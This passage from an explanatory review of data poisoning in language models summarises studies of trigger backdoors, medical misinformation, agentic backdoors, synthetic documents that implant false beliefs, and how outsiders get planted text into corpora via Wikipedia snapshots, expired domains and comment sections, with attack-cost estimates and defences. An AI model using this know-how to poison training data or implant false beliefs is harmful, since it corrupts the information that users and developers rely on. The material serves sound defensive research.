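However, the figure of 250 doesn't mean that 250 web pages could change what a chatbot tells people about vaccines. A model that produces nonsense after a trigger asserts nothing, and no other page in the corpus contradicts the nonsense. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Olmo 3's mix is more than 20 times larger than their largest corpus.

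### False medical claims

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested claims of that kind in a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of the study by the US government's AHRQ PSNet, describes how they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. In one experiment they replaced a million tokens of that dataset, the Pile, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The misinformation made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

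The effect is small, but the Pile already contained a lot of accurate text on the subject. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the problem. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, notes that it used a single training dataset.

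Alber and colleagues assumed that an attack's effect depends on the planted articles' share of the training text. They estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as in their experiment, because the corpus is 20 times as large. If the number of articles matters instead, 2,000 would still be enough. The study can't settle this, because the researchers did not plant the same articles in corpora of different sizes.

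Their proposed defence checks a model's answers rather than its training corpus. It extracts medical claims from an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. Claims with no match get a warning. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though judging by the reported accuracy figures, about one warning in five was a false alarm. The method suits medicine, where experts maintain such databases. It would be much harder to apply to politics or recent history, and even in medicine a true but new finding would have no match.

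### Harder behaviours and hidden targets

Two lines of later work complicate the idea of a small, universal number. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that included planted text associating a trigger with a harmful action, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents.

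With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned, the more successful of two versions of the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. The attack counted as having worked on a prompt if the agent took the harmful action in at least one of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the largest model took the harmful action about half the time.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of documents and the size of the corpus. The table gives results for the less successful version.

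| Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Planted documents | Share of tokens | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
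| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 250 documents, neither version ever worked. With 50,000, the success rate was 0.6%, 20.8% or 0.8% depending on the model, which neither the number of documents nor their share of the training data explains. But each result comes from a single training run, and chance matters a lot. Three runs of the largest model at 0.1% ended with success rates between 3.8% and 20%.

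These results don't directly contradict Souly and colleagues. The documents in the agent study averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly's. Hu and colleagues also measured the effect after post-training, and taking a harmful action is harder to learn than producing nonsense. The number of documents needed to teach one behaviour probably doesn't carry over to another.

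In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used planted text, making up less than 0.005% of the tokens, to teach models a chosen response that appeared nowhere in the corpus. They intended the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. But auditing a corpus by searching for suspicious statements could miss such text, since a search for the response would find nothing.

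### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

The best evidence on beliefs comes from synthetic document finetuning. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all present a false claim as true, then continue training a finished model on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in April 2025 and reported that it could insert all but the most implausible claims. They wanted to use it for safety purposes, such as giving a model false information that would expose hidden bad behaviour, or overwriting dangerous knowledge.

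Slocum and colleagues, whose oven-temperature experiment appeared earlier, measured how many documents the method needs. They implanted one claim at a time, mostly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief in the false claim typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Usually 10,000 documents were enough for plausible claims, but adding more continued to increase belief in implausible ones.

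Models trained on paraphrases of a single description repeated the claim in answer to direct questions about as often as models trained on more varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply it to a related problem. A campaign that republishes one text may therefore change a model's answers to direct questions without changing much else.

Most of the implanted beliefs were hard to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues found that telling the models they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles lowered belief only slightly. Giving a reasoning model more time did not correct the beliefs either. In one case, the model's reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. Across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false claims stayed level or rose with size.

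Ordinary linear probes of the models' internal activations classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes did the same for claims that researchers had only put in the model's instructions, and models often gave up those claims when challenged. Passing an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

A stricter probe searched for any single feature that distinguished the implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted in the same way. It identified most of the falsehoods. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the probe may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than normal web pages.

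*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of work by Wang and colleagues, argues that measurement is the main weakness of this research, since a model's belief-like tendencies may not agree with each other. For example, in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted most on direct political questions and less on distantly related ones, though the training still affected a separate task measuring gender bias.

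### Which facts take

Slocum and colleagues grouped their 24 false claims by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of claim | Example | Text against it in the original corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None | Took easily, and the strict probe could not identify any as false |
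| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some | Took well, and three of five escaped the strict probe |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Some, often specialised | Usually took and survived challenge, but the strict probe identified it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | A great deal | Affected some tasks, but often gave way under criticism |

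The results for events after the cutoff overstate the effect of training, because the untrained model already found many of those claims plausible. In most cases the false version was that a surprising event had not happened.

The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer. It explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's ratings of how plausible each claim was were much weaker predictors.

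### Why competing text may matter

If a backdoor's trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, every document that contains it teaches the same behaviour, however much text on other subjects is added. A claim about vaccines or oven temperatures has to compete with other pages on the subject, and a larger corpus usually contains more of them. Whether a backdoor works may therefore depend on the number of documents containing the trigger, while whether a model adopts a claim on a well-covered subject may depend on the share of pages on that subject that make the claim.

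Imagine a model that reproduces the frequencies in its corpus:

P(planted claim) ≈ n / (n + r × D)

Here n is the number of planted documents, D the number of other documents, and r the fraction of those that make a rival claim. Suppose one page in a million gives the correct oven temperature. A corpus of 100 million pages has 100 correct ones, so 250 planted pages would give the false temperature a probability of 71%. A corpus of 10 billion pages has 10,000 correct ones, and the same 250 pages would give it 2.4%. Getting back to 71% would take 25,000 planted pages, the same share of the corpus as before.

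For a trigger, r is zero, so the formula's result doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. The same is true of an invented subject such as bixonimania, and nearly true of a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists. The formula leaves out the minimum number of examples a model needs to learn anything, which is roughly what Souly and colleagues measured.

So the effect would depend on how much of the corpus's text on that subject is planted, rather than on the planted text's share of the whole corpus. Most studies report the second figure, called the poison rate, which is only a rough substitute for the first. Planted text that makes up 0.001% of a corpus could far outweigh the other text about a small town's history, but the same amount about the Second World War could be negligible.

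The experiment with Llama 2 and Chinese state media fits this account, since 6,400 articles had a large effect on a model that had seen little other Chinese text. Slocum and colleagues' results fit too, because models most easily came to believe claims that little or no text contradicted. When they added an equal amount of ordinary web text, halving the synthetic documents' share of the training text, the models mentioned the claim less often in unrelated conversations but believed it about as much as before. This account predicts that result if the added text is about other things.

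Krestnikov used mathematical problems that put correct and wrong solutions in direct competition. In larger versions of the experiment, which used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, frequency alone would have given the correct solutions a 50% share. They got about 55% when the errors were random and about 43% when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn, so frequency was a good first approximation.

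Berglund and colleagues used invented news outlets to show that a model can favour the source that other text agrees with. *Formality is Favored* (2024) suggests this is why models trained on conflicting claims preferred those from newspapers and scientific reports. If so, a source that contradicts well-documented facts would also lose influence on other subjects. However, Slocum and colleagues found that replacing the people and institutions in their documents with more or less credible ones made almost no difference.

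Studies of ordinary poisoning provide weaker support. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for example, preferences shifted more as the poison rate rose from 0.001% to 0.1%, but raising the rate in a fixed corpus also raises the count. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models general damage, the rise in perplexity on clean text, as a function of the poison rate. Such damage plausibly depends on the rate, since corrupted text competes with the rest of the corpus, but the theory assumes this and doesn't test a fixed count.

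Perhaps an ordinary false claim, like a backdoor, needs a roughly fixed amount of text however much other text the model is trained on, though more than a backdoor does. The experiments on claims used similar amounts. Alber and colleagues used a million tokens on vaccines, and Zhang and colleagues used about a million per comparison, if they divided their text evenly. Slocum and colleagues needed one to five million, in a model that Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

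The order of training offers another explanation. Slocum and colleagues added their documents at the end, when text tends to have more influence. Their 40,000 documents were only about 0.00013% of all the text the model was trained on, but half of the text in the last stage of training. They changed the oven temperature the model gave, even though the original temperature must appear on a huge number of web pages. The formula gives every page the same weight regardless of when it appears in training, so it would have predicted failure. The effect of order also means that a few thousand documents in mid-training could matter much more than the same documents scattered through the main pretraining mix.

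A claim's plausibility also differs from the amount of text that contradicts it. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with the many pages that state the real law, and also with everything the model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites. A false date for an obscure battle conflicts with little outside the pages about that battle, even if all of those pages give the right date. Slocum and colleagues did not count the pages that contradict each claim, so their results can't separate the effect of plausibility from the effect of competing text.

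The agent study counts against the other half of the argument, that a fixed number of documents is enough when the trigger doesn't occur in ordinary text. Its less successful version used such a trigger, but 50,000 documents gave very different results in different models. Post-training may explain part of this, because it teaches the model other ways to respond, which then compete with what it learned from the documents.

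Competing text probably makes a false claim harder to plant, but no experiment has yet shown that the number of documents required grows in proportion to the amount of competing text.

### An experiment that would decide

For a direct test, researchers could train the same 1-billion-parameter model on corpora of 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens. They would plant three kinds of text in each corpus: a harmless backdoor, a claim about an invented subject, and a false claim about a well-covered subject. In one set of runs, the number of planted documents would stay fixed as the corpus grew. In another, their share of the corpus would stay fixed.

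If competing text is what matters, a fixed number of documents should work equally well in all three corpora for the backdoor and the invented subject, but less well for the well-covered subject as the corpus grows. A fixed share of the corpus should keep the false claim's effect roughly constant. If a fixed number worked equally well in all three cases, the argument would be wrong, and large corpora would be much easier to influence than their size suggests.

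A further set of runs should keep the corpus size and the planted documents fixed but remove some of the accurate pages on the subject. This would separate the effect of competition from accurate pages from the effect of dilution in a larger corpus. The researchers would need to count the pages that mention the correct answer, which they could do with labels like those Gottesman and colleagues added to Wikipedia. They should also move the planted documents from the start of training to the end, and test every model after post-training with reworded questions, indirect tasks and challenges.

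Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though computing power is not much of an obstacle. The computing power needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the largest of these runs would need about a seventh of what Souly and colleagues used for one of their 13-billion-parameter models.

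## Tests of whether outsiders can get text into a corpus

In most training experiments, researchers add the planted text directly to the corpus, but an outsider first has to get it past a crawler, an extraction program and a series of filters. Researchers have mostly used simulations to estimate how often this would work, because planting false text on real websites could harm their users.

### Content that changes after a dataset lists it

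*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in popular datasets. One affects datasets that are lists of links, such as LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was published. If a website's domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses.

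In 2023, someone could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's images by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05% of those images, or 0.61% of the images in FaceScrub, an older face dataset. Older datasets tend to contain more links to expired domains, but new ones contain them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release someone could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

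Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and counted the requests for images instead of serving them. Over six months they could have tampered with more than 800 downloads. They checked two datasets and found no signs that anyone had exploited the weakness. Language models are less exposed to it because corpora such as FineWeb contain the text itself instead of links.

The other weakness does affect text. Wikipedia asks developers to use its regular snapshots instead of crawling the site, and it copies articles into them on a predictable schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and based the estimate on the timing of past snapshots and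 how quickly editors had reversed earlier changes. Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small Wikipedias take less time to copy, so their copying schedule is easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

A false edit only matters if a developer uses the snapshot that contains it. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, used only one.

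### What dataset makers changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting lists of links by publishing a hash of each image, so that a download program can reject any image that has changed. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now do this, and the researchers added an option to check the hashes to the most popular download program.

A hash also rejects harmless changes, such as a site resizing its images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded most of the images that still worked. LAION made its hashes optional for this reason, and three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

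For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. A one-day delay would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50% to 90%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the study came out. But *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, still described the snapshot times as known and recommended the same changes, which suggests that Wikipedia had not made them by May 2025.

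Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors. For crawls, the NSA guidance recommends trusting material that appears on many different websites. This would make planting text more expensive, but Waight and colleagues found that text from Chinese state media had spread far beyond official sites, so it would pass easily. The test could also exclude a true fact about a small town, which might appear on only one page.

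### Comments on other people's pages

Because Wikipedia is such a small part of most corpora, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues looked at the rest of the web in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026. Many sites let visitors post comments, which gives outsiders a way to add text to pages they don't own. The researchers estimated the chance that such text would reach a training corpus with a method they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

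P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For the first probability, they searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in their own copies of these pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Resiliparse, the program that extracted text for Dolma 3, kept 71.9% of the questions and answers.

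Finally, they ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rules on length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that still remained. About 5.5% of the original pages passed all of these filters. Deduplication made no difference.

Whether a page survived filtering seems to have depended mainly on the content around the comment. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments, so the filters did not single out the planted ones. The researchers also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. Survival did not rise significantly, which suggests that better wording could not save pages the filters would have rejected anyway.

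Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents, but an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments to reach it. The 3.4% is also probably too high an estimate of where an outsider could post. Only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account, and an archived page doesn't show whether the site has moderators or spam protection.

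Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no sign that this text gets into a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement, because Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the scripts that load advertisements. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not reach. Some slots contained readable text, but advertisers had not written any of it.

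### Planted text in real crawls

The 5.5% survival rate comes from one open pipeline, and other pipelines give very different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI have built to feed crawlers false or meaningless text. One service, Poison Fountain, generates fluent technical writing and code with deliberate errors. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages.

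Researchers collected text from Poison Fountain and ran it through copies of the pipelines that filter text for DCLM, FineWeb and C4. DCLM's pipeline kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, but real technical documentation failed that rule even more often. In a separate test with meaningless text, changing only the page format caused the share kept by FineWeb's pipeline to vary between 0% and 92%.

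About 70% of the Poison Fountain documents that the researchers examined by hand contained an error. Yet DCLM's quality classifier, used alone, rated 42.6% of the service's text good enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Poison Fountain's output reads like the helpful explanations that this classifier scores highly.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also provides a rare check on simulations like HalfLife, because some of this text reached Common Crawl on its own. The six crawls from January to June 2026 stored 564 different documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Common Crawl also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, a similar tool. FineWeb's published data ends before the 2026 crawls, but the researchers searched its documents from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze.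 Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived, and they found one in FineWeb.

One match is thin evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering gives realistic results. It provides little evidence about influence on models, because a few thousand documents are a negligible share of billions and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on them. All of these addresses belonged to the tools' developers, so there is no evidence yet that ordinary site owners who install such tools have got anything into a corpus.

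### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text would survive rewriting by a language model. They followed the approach in *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) and used a small OpenAI model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Nonsense after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |
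| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against backdoors, which need an unusual string of characters to survive unchanged. It is much weaker against false claims, because a good paraphrase is meant to preserve the text's claims. It also protects only the rewritten copy, and Maini and colleagues trained their models on original pages as well, while Nemotron-CC is mostly original text.

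### What models learned from planted comments

Graf and colleagues next tested whether this kind of text changes a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, adding planted exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model's training data included 40 exchanges about one pair. The researchers then tested the model on 20 new exchanges, each with two answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer that matched the planted preference.

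The clean base model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured name 52.5% of the time, close to chance. A poisoned version, with planted text making up 0.1% of its training tokens, chose it 71.5% of the time. After post-training on ordinary conversations, the gap between the two fell from 19 points to less than 3.

The table compares the smallest and largest models. The amounts of planted text are estimates based on roughly 40 training tokens per parameter for each model.

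| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share of corpus | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
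| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

In the base models, the shift follows the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the corpus. The three intermediate-size models fit this pattern too. This is some evidence that planting a claim, like planting a backdoor, can take a fairly constant amount of text even as the corpus grows. However, the clean models had almost no preference to overcome, and few web pages directly compare, say, Citroën with Renault. Larger models may also learn more from each example.

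The larger models kept less of the effect after post-training. If this trend continues, comments would have very little influence on the preferences of a finished commercial chatbot. But the largest model here is tiny by current standards, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that similar biases survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports that sensitivity to planted gibberish changes with both model size and training progress, which is another reason for caution about extrapolating.

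In the main experiment, the comments labeled each exchange as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and a filter could easily detect those labels. Exchanges without labels shifted the largest base model almost as much, by 18.2 points, but had no measurable effect after post-training.

The exchanges were also repeated many times, as in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiment. If each was about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each one roughly 260 times even at the lowest poison rate.

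### How many comments an attack would need

Dividing the number of planted comments needed by the chance of inclusion gives the number of pages an attacker would have to try:

attempts = comments needed / P(included)

If 250 documents are enough, as they were for Souly and colleagues' nonsense backdoor, an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily do this.

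They don't work out the case in which planted text's share of tokens matters, but the same formula applies. If planted text had to make up 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, an attacker would need 150 million tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that would take 3 million surviving comments and about 2.3 billion attempts, slightly more than the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's whole November 2026 crawl.

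Each attempt in these calculations is a randomly chosen page. Most pages have no comments, and the last column of the table counts only the pages that have them. The middle row uses the amount of text that Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false claim.

| Assumption | Comments needed in the corpus | Pages tried | Pages with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of any length | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
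| 1 to 5 million tokens | 20,000 to 100,000 | 15 to 77 million | 0.5 to 2.6 million |
| 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens | 3 million | 2.3 billion | 78 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 12,000, so whether the attack is practical depends almost entirely on which assumption holds. The lowest estimate, 190,000 attempts, is doubtful even for a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' documents were more than 30 times as long as these comments. Matching their total amount of text would take about 6.5 million attempts. Rewriting also removes most backdoors, though only from the rewritten part of a corpus.

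For false claims, the middle row is probably the most realistic, though its number may be too low. Slocum and colleagues added their documents at the end of training, while an attacker who posts comments can't choose when a model sees them. The number would also depend on how much other text covers the subject.

The formula also ignores moderators and spam filters, which would probably detect someone posting millions of comments. Nobody outside the large commercial laboratories knows how well the 0.13% figure describes their pipelines. Their crawlers may visit different sites, and their extraction programs may already discard comments.

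### Defences and their costs

Graf and colleagues propose that developers either remove comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of a page. Some text extractors can already remove them. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation describes a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and the *Core functions* page for Trafilatura, which FineWeb's pipeline uses, lists an option to include or exclude comments. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that Trafilatura is designed to capture comments, lists and tables, while another extractor, jusText, mainly keeps full sentences.

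Removing comments may barely lower benchmark scores. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared models trained on text from different extractors and reported average scores of 44.0% for Resiliparse, 44.3% for Trafilatura and 44.7% for jusText. The comparison didn't isolate comments, though, and benchmarks may not measure what comments contribute, such as a reader's correction of a mistake in a recipe. On forums, visitors' posts are the main content, so removing them all would lose some of the web's best practical advice, while keeping them would leave attackers a place to post.

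Another proposal is to compare snapshots of a page and treat recently added visitor text as higher risk. This would give moderators time to delete a planted comment before a developer trained on it. But 35% of the URLs in the November crawl were new to the archive, so they had no earlier version to compare. The method would also flag genuine comments posted between crawls. A developer who instead preferred older versions of pages would miss later corrections.

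Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would be easy to automate, but it would penalise small blogs for the way they handle comments, whatever the quality of their articles. It would also do nothing about false claims that people or governments publish on their own sites.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* suggests blocking addresses that people have publicly identified as sources of poisoned text. This takes little effort, but it would have missed the two Iocaine sites, which supplied 88.5% of the captured documents, because no post in the study had disclosed them.

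The study also recommends checking the claims themselves, which would address the problem more directly, but current automated checks may not be reliable enough. When six language models tried to identify the errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The human reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92. With agreement this low between models and reviewers, a developer who used such a check on billions of pages would probably delete a lot of accurate text and still miss many errors.

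The NSA guidance recommends adding more clean data to outnumber planted examples. Souly and colleagues' later results suggest this would do little against a backdoor, though it might help against false claims if the new text covers the same subject.

Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post and moderating comments. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a stricter default setting there could protect many sites whose owners have never thought about training data, though it would also make it harder for genuine readers to comment. For any one developer, removing comments during extraction would be more certain, because it could bring the 71.9% in the HalfLife formula close to zero wherever the program recognises them. None of these studies measured how much either change would reduce the 0.13%.

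## Case reports of seeding, and what deployed chatbots show

Governments, activists and marketers already publish text in the hope that AI models will repeat it, and chatbots sometimes do. But a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have found it through a web search. In that case, the campaign has changed the chatbot's answer but not the underlying model. Many reports of successful "poisoning" describe such cases.

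### How to tell a learned claim from a retrieved one

The most direct check is to switch off search and ask again. Many developers sell access to their models without a search tool, so this is possible even with closed models. If the model still makes the claim, it didn't look it up. It may not have learned it either, because the question itself can supply the claim. One question in NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit by a company that rates news sites, was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" The Ukrainian president did no such thing, but a model that had never come across the story might accept the premise and invent a reason. A fair test therefore also needs similar false claims that nobody has published:

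learned effect ≈ P(repeats planted claim) − P(repeats unpublished claim)

If a model with search off accepts 12% of the planted claims and 10% of claims that were never published, training on planted text explains only about two percentage points of the 12%.

Dates also help distinguish training from retrieval, since a model can't have been trained on a claim that first appeared after its training data ended. Stated cutoffs can be wrong by months, so this works best when the claim appeared long after the cutoff. A chatbot that repeats a claim within days of its publication has almost certainly retrieved it, because training and releasing a model takes much longer.

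If a chatbot's answer links to a page that makes the claim, the chatbot probably found the claim through a web search. A missing link is only weak evidence that the claim came from training data, because some searches leave no citations. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

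Researchers can be sure that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, did not run a search. If a base model continues an article word for word from its first sentence, it almost certainly trained on a copy. This shows that the model memorised the text, but not that it would assert the article's claims when asked about them.

### Pravda and the 33% figure

The Pravda network, which is separate from the old Soviet newspaper, is a group of websites that republish content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard counted 150 domains and dated the launch to April 2022. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Very few people read them, and one of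 the network's English sites had 955 visitors a month.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard also points to a talk in January 2025 by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI", but it doesn't say that Dougan runs the Pravda network. The network's own intention is a reasonable inference from its enormous output and tiny readership. However, copying and translating articles by machine is cheap enough that an operator might do it just to impress whoever pays.

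In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread. It put each claim to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard still counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious.

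Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles, which suggests the chatbots retrieved them. In at least one case, the dates support this. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025. The audit came out about two weeks later, too soon for any chatbot then on the market to have learned the story in pretraining.

The other answers are harder to classify. All ten chatbots repeated at least one claim, including two that never cited sources. Those two may have learned the claim in training, found it through a search without showing a link, or repeated the premise of a leading question. NewsGuard published only combined results, so outsiders can't examine these two separately.

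### Data voids as a rival explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for using obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. In April 2025 they ran their own test on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They entered 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's, four times per chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

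All 34 links came from questions about obscure details, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda because data voids leave them without better sources, not because Russia has groomed them.

The low rates are good evidence that ordinary users rarely met Pravda's claims. I would be less sure of the explanation.

Planted text has the least competition on obscure subjects, so a successful grooming campaign would probably show up there first. Alyukov and colleagues instead expected it to produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or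 not Western media cover the subject.

Gemini's error rate implies that it gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but it rarely or never cited Pravda. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini may have learned the false claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. The researchers can't tell which, because they used the chatbots' normal web interfaces and did not repeat the questions with search off.

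### The 2026 measurements

The largest audit so far is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. It analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated.

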